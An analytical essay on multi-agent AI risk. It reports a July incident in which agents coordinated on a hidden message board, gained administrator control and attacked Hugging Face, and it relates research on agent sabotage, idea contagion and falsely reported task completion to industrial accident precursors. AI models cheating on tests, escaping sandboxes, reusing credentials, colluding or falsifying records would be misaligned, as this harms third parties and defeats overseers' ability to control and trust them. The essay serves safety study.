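A developer who makes each agent ten times safer and then runs ten times as many has the same total risk. The risk per job is still lower, so a clinic that uses a single agent is better off.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. When Anthropic set 30 agents to build a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Misconduct could cluster in the same way. Suppose one batch in a hundred has a flaw that makes 1% of its 20,000 agents misbehave, and no agents misbehave in the other batches. The average is still two misbehaving agents per batch, but the chance that a given batch has any drops from 86% to 1%, and the flawed batch has about 200. A company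 could easily run 50 batches without seeing any misconduct and conclude that its agents don't misbehave.

In July, it didn't take such bad luck for agents to set up a message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent behind the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two boards among tens of thousands of agents is roughly the rate in the 86% example. That rate probably understates how readily agents would have set up boards, since those that came across an existing one had no need to.

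### What extra time does

If an agent's chance of straying from its task is the same every hour, then a thousand agents working for a day are as likely to produce at least one failure of this kind as one agent working for a thousand days. The thousand agents are more dangerous, because the people in charge have a day to notice a problem instead of almost three years.

The chance of trouble in any given hour may well rise as an agent runs out of legitimate things to try. If it rises in proportion to the time already spent, doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the total chance of trouble, provided that chance is small, while doubling the number of agents only doubles it.

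OpenAI's measurements suggest that longer runs raise the chance of failure. OpenAI gave its agents different limits on written reasoning, some far higher than its products allow. The more reasoning it allowed, the more likely a model was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. Reasoning is a better measure of run length here than hours, because an agent can spend most of a night waiting for tests to finish.

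Task difficulty mattered at least as much. The 198 tasks that no model had solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed no more than about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be done in the intended way, according to Wijk and colleagues, which is more than the 22% OpenAI counts as unsolved. The two figures are compatible if models reached some correct answers by other routes.

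Task difficulty also complicates the finding about time. An agent with a solvable task finishes and stops, so the agents still running after two days are mostly stuck. Long runs are therefore partly a symptom of broken tasks. OpenAI chose the reasoning budgets itself, which partly answers this objection, but a larger budget makes no difference to an agent that has already finished. The risk seems to depend on time spent stuck, so an agent that makes steady progress for a week may be safer than one that has been stuck for a few hours.

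In a very different experiment, agents showed little initiative over two weeks. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents in February, each on its own virtual machine with an email account, persistent memory and an unrestricted command line. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus. Twenty researchers spent the two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

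People got agents to misbehave in eleven documented cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, gave away private information, ran destructive commands and used up computing resources without limit. Agents also picked up unsafe practices from one another. Several reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished, and one disabled its own email program to protect a secret but didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

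But the agents almost never started projects on their own. They kept asking for detailed instructions, including one whose owner had told it to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this, though the pattern continued after an update fixed some of the faults. The experiment is good evidence that a few agents with wide access are easy to misuse. We can learn little from it about what a persistent agent would do in the same two weeks, because these agents mostly waited for somebody to speak to them.

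Agents' persistence comes partly from their developers. OpenAI trained for it, and in the Fermat experiment that Martin describes, the surrounding software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

### From one start to many

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads by the average number of people each patient infects. The same number, R, can describe how agents recruit other agents into unsanctioned activity. If R is 0.5, each agent that starts such activity leads to two participants on average, including itself, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 2. If R is above 1, each round of recruits tends to be bigger than the last. With an R of 2, the tenth round would bring in 1,024 agents.

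The next table adds spread between agents to the earlier example of 20,000 runs with an average of two starts. It assumes that every agent can reach every other, that recruits join at random and that nobody intervenes.

| R | Chance that a given start takes off | Chance that at least one does | Agents drawn in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None | About 2 per start |
| 0.9 | None | None | About 10 per start |
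| 1.1 | 18% | 30% | About 3,500 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 69% | About 11,700 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | About 15,900 |

R is the average number of other agents to which each affected agent spreads a failure. A small increase in R, from 0.9 to 1.1, can turn an outbreak of ten agents into one of thousands. Even when R is above 1, many outbreaks die out early by chance, so a company may see several harmless ones before a large one.

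R is the number of agents that see a message multiplied by the share that act on it. Adding agents doesn't change R if each agent can write to only one partner, but it raises R if they all read the same board, because each message then has more readers. If 1% of readers act on what they see, R is 0.5 on a board with 50 readers and 2 on a board with 200. This is the best reason to think that having more agents is dangerous in itself, because extra agents on a shared service start more failures and also make each failure more likely to spread.

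The July records fit this model only loosely. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted, but only 23 more joined them in the next three hours, whereas an unchecked epidemic would have sped up. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and the final total of 1,200 was only a few per cent of all the agents running. Most agents either never looked at the board or had no use for it.

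Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that it is unclear how strong the spread was, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have brought together agents that had already left their tasks, without persuading agents that were still on task to leave theirs.

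The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that agents influence each other. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read files on the company's servers, and within hours the share was over 90%. These agents were already misbehaving, but most had been working on other ways to cheat, and they switched to attacking a company because of what another agent had found. This suggests that contact between agents mainly makes misconduct more serious, rather than more common. The research model's training fits this pattern, since serious unauthorised communication rose while OpenAI found that the overall rate stayed fairly level.

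A group can also do things that a single agent can't, however long it runs. In July an agent stopped when it submitted its answer, so only the agents still running could learn from what happened next, and several experiments depended on this. But the advantage may be small for work that is easy to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The group found 266 flaws, while agents working alone found 21 with about a quarter as much model output. Roughly half of the group's flaws were in code that the lone agents hadn't been told to search, and on the code that both searched, the cost per flaw was similar. Anderson replies that a real attack benefits more from having many agents, because many can act before the defenders respond.

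### Whether agents follow one another

Researchers have begun to measure the share of agents that act on what others send them. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested four model setups in 20 scenarios where an agent had the opportunity to do something prohibited. The agents caused harm in 0–5% of cases on normal tasks, but in 40–95% when they were given a half-finished record of harmful work, written by a modified model, and told to continue. Asking outright for the same harmful result worked 5–45 percentage points less often than giving them the record.

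Agents may thus continue work they would rarely start and might refuse if asked to do. At the lowest of those rates, 40%, R would exceed 1 if each affected agent handed its work to three others. But Wu and colleagues tested only one handover, not a chain of them. The agent also received the harmful record as its own work in progress, which is probably more persuasive than a note from an unfamiliar source.

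Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, did look for chains. They put six agents on a coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread. Another model had refined the wording over many generations to make it as contagious as possible. In one case the idea was a devotion to whales, and a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted it, drifted away from coding and recorded a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" in their memory files.

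Harmful ideas spread less well. Three models adopted the belief that AI should dominate humans, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Ideas also tended to die out when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass them on. A short warning in their instructions made agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

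Unlike ideas about whales, which don't help with a programming job, the July messages offered stuck agents a way to pass their test. A warning about strange ideas may be less effective against a useful tip from another agent, and nobody has reported testing such a warning in those conditions. Anderson suspects that ideas that would spread by themselves are hard to reproduce in an experiment.

The timing of a warning probably matters too. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that beliefs among agents have a tipping point, and that an established belief is harder to remove than to prevent. Giving an agent a simple contrary belief beforehand could stop it from accepting the new one. A one-sentence warning in the launch instructions might therefore work better than a stern correction two days later.

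### One credential for many agents

Suppose a thousand agents each hold a key to a different project. If one agent misuses its key, the damage is limited to one project. If they all share a key that opens every project, the same misuse exposes all thousand. The chance of misuse hasn't changed, but the expected damage is a thousand times greater. A shared key also makes the agents look alike in the access logs, and cancelling it also stops the agents that didn't misuse it.

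OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same login for the package service. In May, that login alone let the agents leave each other notes, and in June they used it as the starting point for gaining administrator control. OpenAI stopped issuing the login to new research work in early July, but the agents were soon leaving notes again.

Agents can also share credentials without anyone intending it, as one did in July when it posted the logins of 14 Hugging Face users. Anderson notes that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used accounts that other agents had created, and coordinated between separate runs through public code repositories. Separate keys therefore limit the damage only if agents can't share them or if each key works only in the run it was made for.

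### Sabotage and truces

Agents can fail as a group even when no agent spreads a problem to another. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent repeated its requests up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs through, which would have been a minor problem with only one agent. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

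Agents behaved worse when their instructions conflicted. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, killed each other's programs and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's work.

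In many of these groups, the agents then worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't enemies, removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't settle within the four hours.

That is the most encouraging result on groups so far, although Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace with them. A four-hour delay before a truce is acceptable when agents are working on a test program, but not on a hospital's records. These agents also had a conflict to resolve, whereas the agents in July mostly agreed with each other and so had no reason to object.

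Groups of agents are also poor at listening to a lone dissenter. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on a choice where the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option and facts known to only one member favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. A group may similarly fail to heed the one agent that knows a plan is harmful.

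The way a group of agents is organized can help it cope with failures. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams coped better with faulty members when agents challenged each other's output or an inspector read their messages. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, includes a failed attack in which agents coordinated over suspicious requests. Correction also lowers R. If half of the agents drawn in drop out before they recruit anyone, an R of 1.5 falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out.

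### A thousand agents on a task they could finish

Large groups have also done long, difficult work without reported harm. The 1,000 agents in Martin's experiment ran for a combined total of more than three years and produced a computer-checked proof. It was one-seventh as long as Anthropic's September version and took a third as much model output. The agents could claim tasks and leave notes in a shared database, which let them communicate as freely as the July agents did.

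One such run is weak evidence about rare behaviour. If the true rate of unsanctioned behaviour were one in 10,000, the 1,000 agents would still have a 90% chance of showing none. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent agent runs with no unsanctioned behaviour.

It is much better evidence that many agents, a long run and a shared message board aren't enough to cause trouble. Martin's team had arranged nearly everything else differently. Other agents had already finished the task, and Martin's agents started with 47 results from that earlier proof and a sketch of the route. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which could reach the outside only through a single gateway. Besides the automatic check on every command, a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. The agents also had an official channel, which people could read, so they didn't need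 to look for a secret one.

The two cases differed in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference explains their outcomes. An experimenter could find out by running the same large group of agents with and without impossible tasks, and with and without a shared service, but no company has published such a test.

Broken tasks are a strong candidate. Suppose 93% of the agents on the July board were stuck on unsolved tasks, matching the share of unsolved tasks among those they discussed. Removing those tasks would have removed 93% of the possible founders and 93% of the audience for any message, reducing an R of 5 to 0.35. Repairing a test could then reduce the risk far more than halving the number of agents.

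Weak separation between agents is the other candidate, and it is common. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running agent tests from public code. In one tool's default setup, two agents that were supposed to be separate shared a network, and the researchers passed data from one to the other. The same attempt failed in another tool, which gave each project its own network. In the first tool, cutting off the receiving agent's network also blocked the transfer, but the agent could still work on its own machine. With such separation, a company running 20,000 agents would face about two isolated starts, which is an ordinary problem for a security team.

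Neither remedy will always be available. Developers can remove impossible tasks from a test once they identify them, but a customer who asks for something impossible usually doesn't know it. Agents on a large project also have to share code, data and messages to gain much from working as a group.

Anderson also argues that the tasks that defeat agents will change as agents improve. Agents look for help when they are stuck, and more capable agents will get stuck on more ambitious aims, so the groups they form may have more ambitious aims too. The groups that survive a clear-out may also be the more persistent and better hidden ones. The July evidence for this is mixed. Agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it, but they kept trying to pass a test throughout five days and 70,000 messages.

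## Whether small accidents predict large ones in other industries

No software agent has caused a catastrophe, so anyone who treats the July attack as a warning assumes that small failures predict large ones. Safety engineers have debated that assumption for almost a century, mostly in relation to factories, refineries and nuclear reactors. Some disasters followed almost the same steps as an earlier minor event, but dangers have also grown unnoticed because accident rates were low.

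### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published an estimate that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. This became the best-known ratio in industrial safety, and safety managers usually draw it as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

According to *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), Heinrich's theory has come to include two claims: that minor incidents outnumber severe ones in a triangular ratio, and that both have similar causes. The second claim is the useful one because, if cuts and deaths have the same causes, a factory can prevent deaths by studying cuts, which are far more common.

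The evidence for the ratio is poor. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes an unsuccessful search for Heinrich's original research. Even Heinrich's co-author on a later edition of his book had only the earlier editions to work from, and those are inconsistent. The 1931 edition states that all 330 accidents have the same cause. Later editions drop this, and the third adds that the accidents all involve the same person, without mentioning any new data. The fourth, in 1959, puts the sample at more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculates that a sample of that size would have required records of over 4,500 accidents in which nobody was hurt, and companies rarely kept such records.

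Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation official as a "major injury", and most of these weren't fractures. Many people also misread the term as a death or a maiming, but his ratio doesn't estimate how many small accidents precede a death. One ratio also can't fit every kind of accident. For a builder who steps backwards into an open shaft on the tenth floor, the triangle implies a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt, which is far too high for a fall from that height.

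Harmless events outnumber harmful ones in other fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and under 1% caused major harm. But serious outcomes can be rarer than mild ones whether or not they share causes, so these proportions are not evidence that they do.

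A better test is whether serious accidents become rarer when minor ones do. Manuele cites American injury claims from 1999 to 2003, when the number worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as the number worth less than $2,000, and the number worth more than $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. Serious injuries therefore became rarer too, but far more slowly than they would have if all injuries had the same causes.

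The 2018 study of Heinrich's triangle found more support for him. Among over 25,000 workplaces, those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death, although the triangle's shape depended on how the researchers graded severity. Both findings can be true, because a badly run site may have more accidents of every kind, but giving its workers better gloves to reduce hand injuries won't prevent an explosion.

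### The refinery with a good injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped far too much flammable liquid into a tower. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack and out into the open air, where the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary offices close to the stack, and injured about 180.

The refinery's recorded injury rate had been well below the industry's average, even though major accidents had killed three people there in 2004. Investigators concluded that BP had relied on the injury rate as a sign of overall safety. That rate mostly reflects falls, strains and cuts. A faulty level gauge on a tower or a decision to put offices beside a vent doesn't affect it until the tower overflows.

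Texas City is the standard example of how a falling number of minor injuries can mislead managers about the risk of a major accident. But other, smaller events there did point to the danger. In the ten years before the accident, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the tower had been too full during most recent start-ups. Managers could have learned much more about the danger from those events than from minor injuries.

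### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The closest precursor to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, describes the sequence in *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. A false signal cut off the water to one of the plant's steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open. Cooling water escaped through the valve, but a gauge showed a high water level. About 25 minutes later, an operator realised that the valve was stuck and closed a second valve behind it.

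Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a similar sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there didn't shut off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the reactor core melted.

After the accident a congressman asked how likely such events had been. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), which advises the NRC, had three of its fellows work out the odds for reactors of this design:

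| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The reactor loses its main supply of feedwater | 3 times a year |
| The relief valve opens and then sticks | 3% |
| Operators had not already blocked off the valve | 50% |
| Operators cut back the emergency cooling water | 2.7% |
| All of the above | About 0.0012 times a year |
| Operators then shut off the leak, as at Davis-Besse | 99.9% |
| Operators fail to shut it off, as at Three Mile Island | 12.5% |

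The last two estimates describe different plants, so they don't add up to 100%. The two events were nearly identical until the last step, when Davis-Besse's operators had longer to find the leak because the plant was running at only 9% power.

Davis-Besse had also exposed a fault that other plants shared. Operators at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling water because the gauge made the system look full. The committee's fellows doubted that this was the operators' mistake, since the written procedure called for it. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, makes a similar point in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

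An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, had urged colleagues to correct the instructions, but the correction didn't reach Three Mile Island in time. The NRC memo *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* refers to press reports that the company's findings might have prevented the accident, or made it much less severe, if operators had received them promptly.

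### How the NRC scores an event

In 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC study possible precursors systematically, and the agency set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts take something that went wrong at a plant and estimate the chance that it would have led to reactor core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the estimate is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

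The storm that hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020 illustrates the method. Winds of up to about 130 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources, and the reactor shut down automatically. Two diesel generators supplied electricity for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of them, but operators bypassed the strainer. The generator kept running, and the core was not damaged.

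The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) starts from a computer model of how failures at the plant could combine to damage the core. It sets the chance of losing outside power to 100%, because that had happened, and marks the strainer as clogged. Equipment that had worked, such as the generators, keeps its usual chance of failing. The report then adds up the probabilities of every combination of further failures that would have damaged the core.

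The total was 8 in 10,000. The largest contribution, 35%, came from a sequence in which both generators and both remaining high-pressure cooling systems fail, and nobody restores power within half an hour. Without the plant's portable emergency pumps and generators, the total would have been about ten times higher. Engineers can therefore use the score to see which protections mattered, and this is more useful to them than knowing that nobody was hurt.

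Scores also keep many trivial events from hiding a few serious ones. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, including the Duane Arnold storm, account for about 65% of the total risk. A plain count would give each of these the same weight as a generator failing a routine test.

The historical record allows a rough check of the method. The scores of the significant precursors that the NRC lists from June 1973 until Three Mile Island add up to about 0.9, so we would expect roughly one core-damage accident, and there was one. The scores since then add up to about 0.1, and no American power reactor has had such an accident in that time. This is encouraging, but one accident can't confirm a method, and 0.7 of the 0.9 comes from just two events, a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and an instrument failure at Rancho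 Seco in 1978.

The Davis-Besse event scored only one in a thousand, hundreds of times lower than either of those. The score measures how close an event came to damaging that reactor on that day, but not how badly the same failure might go at another plant running at full power, which is what turned out to matter.

The scores also depend heavily on which failures analysts treat as connected. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that the probability of a past sequence is "ill-defined", because it depends on which other sequences analysts count as the same kind of event. Representatives of the French utility Électricité de France told the committee that the usual method would put the probability of the Three Mile Island accident at around 3 in 10 million. When they allowed for operator errors that linked the failures, the figure rose to as high as 6 in 1,000, or 20,000 times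 the original estimate.

### Extrapolating from a heavy tail

Precursor scoring requires a detailed model of the system. Insurers who cover losses from cyberattacks and computer failures have no such model of the world's computers, so some researchers extrapolate from the sizes of past losses. These losses have a heavy tail, meaning rare, very large events make up much of the total.

The usual tool is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds some size x is proportional to 1/x^α. The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Losses above $10 million are a tenth as common as losses above $1 million if α is 1, and a hundredth as common if α is 2.

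Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 losses above $1 million. A billion is a thousand times a million, so the expected number of losses above $1 billion is 1,000 × (1/1,000)^α.

| Tail exponent α | Expected losses above $1 billion | Expected losses above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

The same thousand losses could thus make a billion-dollar loss almost certain or almost unthinkable, depending on the exponent.

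Published estimates of the exponent α for cyber losses are low, which makes very large losses more likely. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, put it at 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of personal identities lost in each event. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports exponents generally below 1 for financial losses from 2008 to 2020, regardless of business sector. Even a small error in the exponent matters. The number of billion-dollar losses in the table would rise from eight to 16 if α were 0.6 and fall to four if it were 0.8.

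When the exponent is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The average of past losses never stabilizes, because a new loss eventually outweighs most of what came before. With an exponent of 0.7, Maillart and Sornette's formula implies that doubling the observation period multiplies total losses by about 2.7. According to the 2021 study, this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

All these forecasts work only if the same process produces small and large losses. A curve fitted to sprained ankles at Texas City would not have predicted the explosion, because sprains and tower overflows have unrelated causes.

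Maillart and Sornette's explanation of the 0.7 exponent shows where the condition might fail for cyber losses. Large organisations are rarer than small ones, roughly in proportion to their size, and the largest possible loss grows as size to the power 1.3. Together these imply an exponent of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which is within their margin of error. If they are right, the tail is heavy because some organisations are enormous, and it should end at the largest loss the biggest organisation could suffer. A larger loss would require an event that hits many organisations at once, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Records of breaches at single companies contain little information about how often such events will happen.

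*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) uses smaller losses, the "kittens", to estimate how often to expect catastrophes of $100 billion or more, because there have been too few large events to study directly. It finds that a power law plausibly describes the whole range. But the estimate depends on the assumption that small and large losses follow the same distribution, which can't be tested properly without data on more large losses. The estimate is reasonable to use for setting aside money, but it is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

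### Damaged seals and lucky escapes

Even a small failure that does predict a large one can make people less careful. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal it. Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and found more damage on later flights.

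Each safe return of the space shuttle made the damage to its O-rings easier to accept. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to about a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, objected that the rings weren't designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was happening that the engineers didn't understand.

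The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather might stiffen the rings. *Challenger* took off the next day at about 36°F (2°C). The earlier flights with damage showed no clear link to temperature, because damage had occurred on both cool and warm days. The link became obvious when the commission later added the flights without damage. All four earlier launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest launches would be about one in 300.

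In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, some of whom worked at NASA, to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. All participants read about the same questionable decisions, but some read that the mission succeeded, others that it failed, and others that it escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much higher than the one whose mission failed.

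In another experiment, participants decided whether a rover on Mars should drive on through a dust storm or wait. Everyone received the same odds that the storm would wreck the rover's wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through milder storms unharmed, and they were more willing to drive on. The earlier escapes made the same odds feel less dangerous, even though they gave participants no good reason to drive on, since participants already knew the odds for this storm.

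When nobody knows the odds of a disaster, surviving the risk can be evidence that it is small. But a safe outcome that depended on luck is much weaker evidence than it seems. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people become complacent after a near miss if they notice that disaster was avoided, but more careful if they notice that it almost happened. The decisions they studied were mostly hypothetical, with little at stake, but the engineers and managers who dealt with the O-rings also became used to the damage, even though lives depended on their decisions.

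### When a small event is informative

A small event is most informative when one or two more failures would have turned it into a large one. Davis-Besse and the eight releases from the stack at Texas City both meet this test. Investigators have to trace an event step by step to establish whether it does.

To predict a large accident, a small one also has to involve something capable of great harm. Manuele, a critic of Heinrich, accepts that frequent minor accidents may predict serious ones when they involve a powerful source of energy, such as a moving vehicle or a live electrical circuit. A forklift that keeps clipping a shelf may one day crush somebody, but frequent paper cuts don't predict a severe injury.

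What stopped the event matters just as much. The outcome is reassuring if the event was stopped by a barrier that would work equally well next time, but not if it depended on a quiet day or an unusually alert supervisor. The Davis-Besse reactor's core survived, but the reactor was running at low power, which gave its operators time they wouldn't have had at full power.

To forecast from small events, people also need to know how often nothing went wrong, as the O-ring data showed. The system also has to stay similar enough for the old figures to apply. The NRC can compare precursors across decades partly because reactors change slowly, and it still updates its models as plants add equipment. A record of failures becomes less useful much faster if engineers replace the system every few months.

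The information also has to reach people who can act on it. Wei and Heim consider American aviation the best model of voluntary reporting. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects reports of close calls and removes the names, and the regulator usually can't use the reports as grounds for punishment. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railways set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it wasn't working.

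## Whether small AI incidents have foretold larger ones

AI has far fewer incident reports to learn from than aviation, which has two million. The attack on Hugging Face is the best test of whether small AI failures foretell larger ones, because companies had been recording agents' misconduct for months beforehand.

### Six months of cheating before July

In early 2026, the typical known case of reward hacking involved a single agent that edited a test so it would pass, or read an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. Developers knew that this could go further. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its Mythos Preview model appeared to be its best-aligned release so far, but sometimes took "concerning actions" to get around obstacles. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour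 emerged only after a 24-hour review, once Anthropic's staff were using the model.

Much of this happened again in July, when agents met obstacles they couldn't get past honestly and looked for ways around them. Anyone who had read the earlier cases could have predicted that some agents would try to cheat on a test full of impossible tasks.

The size and organisation of the attack were much harder to predict from the earlier cases. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra lists what she got wrong when she knew that an attack had happened but hadn't yet seen the records. She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent launched several helpers. She thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be a garbled account of something ordinary. She didn't expect agents to risk their own tasks for the group, or to put so much work into falsifying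 their records.

Others had issued general warnings. Hammond and colleagues listed collusion between agents as a type of failure in 2025, and Toner says researchers had long expected such behaviour. But before July, nobody seems to have published a forecast that hundreds of separate runs would find each other, divide up the work and attack a company.

A closer precursor to the July attack was discovered only afterwards. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' systems during a hacking test, after it had been unable to abandon its task. Anthropic did not discover this until August. The January incident was much closer to the July attack than an agent editing a test file is, because the January agent was already attacking real systems and differed mainly in acting alone.

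The January break-in is one of four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems without permission. In each, the model had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its first search, of 141,006 runs, had found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The behaviour was rare mostly because the circumstances that led to it were rare. When Anthropic recreated those circumstances with a task that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time.

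One of the four incidents also ended well by luck. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that incident, it usually continued the attack.

### What OpenAI could have learned, and when

The earliest file that OpenAI knows agents left on its package service dates from 20 April. It would have meant little to anyone who noticed it, because agents write files all the time. The notes from mid-May were more informative because agents asked others for a missing file, which showed they had worked out that others could read their messages. On 26 May, an internal team saw the message board in use and noticed forbidden internet access. By then, OpenAI could have learned that one service was failing both to separate its agents and to keep them offline. It could also have checked whether a model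 then in training was learning the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier incidents involving Hugging Face. On 13 May, an agent searched the site for a missing file using a login that somebody had left exposed online. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed logins and used them to set up a repository and a small app there. The agents were doing unrelated work, and OpenAI has no evidence that the incidents were connected to the July attack. They are still a close precursor, because stuck agents used strangers' logins at the same company, most recently less than seven weeks before the attack.

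None of this stopped the training. At the time, OpenAI monitored agents' written reasoning mainly in its staff's coding work and largely left out training and tests. The company also admits that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, so it may have been unclear who should act. In its report, OpenAI doesn't say what the team did with its discovery.

The alert of 27 June should have been enough for the on-call staff to stop the test. They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator control the day before, but they had identified the cause of the alert, so they knew that agents practising attacks with their safety filters off weren't staying inside the test. Perhaps they let the test continue because signs of hacking looked normal in a test of hacking, much as O-ring damage came to look normal at NASA.

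A pause would have caused little disruption, since OpenAI had to stop its cybersecurity tests the following week anyway. The company is now writing rules that make unauthorised coordination between runs enough on its own to trigger an escalation, and that make clear who may halt a test.

The outage of 4 July interrupted the tests only until 7 July. Investigators found an administrator-level break-in and an account that agents had created to keep their access. These findings could have shown that agents would take over a system and try to keep control of it. But the leaders, unaware of the message board, fixed only the security fault. On 6 July, hours after the rebuilt service came online, it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. The rejections suggested that agents were still trying, though an engineer could also take them as proof that the repair worked. Agents were back on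 the internet on 8 July.

These signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff received that summer, or how many came to nothing. If there were hundreds, it is easier to see why someone dismissed this one. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, which would help to supply these numbers.

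### Deleted databases and takeovers

Database deletions seem to have little in common with an AI takeover. The agent that wiped PocketOS's data made a bad guess during a routine job. A takeover of the kind Cotra describes would need agents that pursued an unwanted aim for months, worked together and stayed hidden, and the deletion involved none of that.

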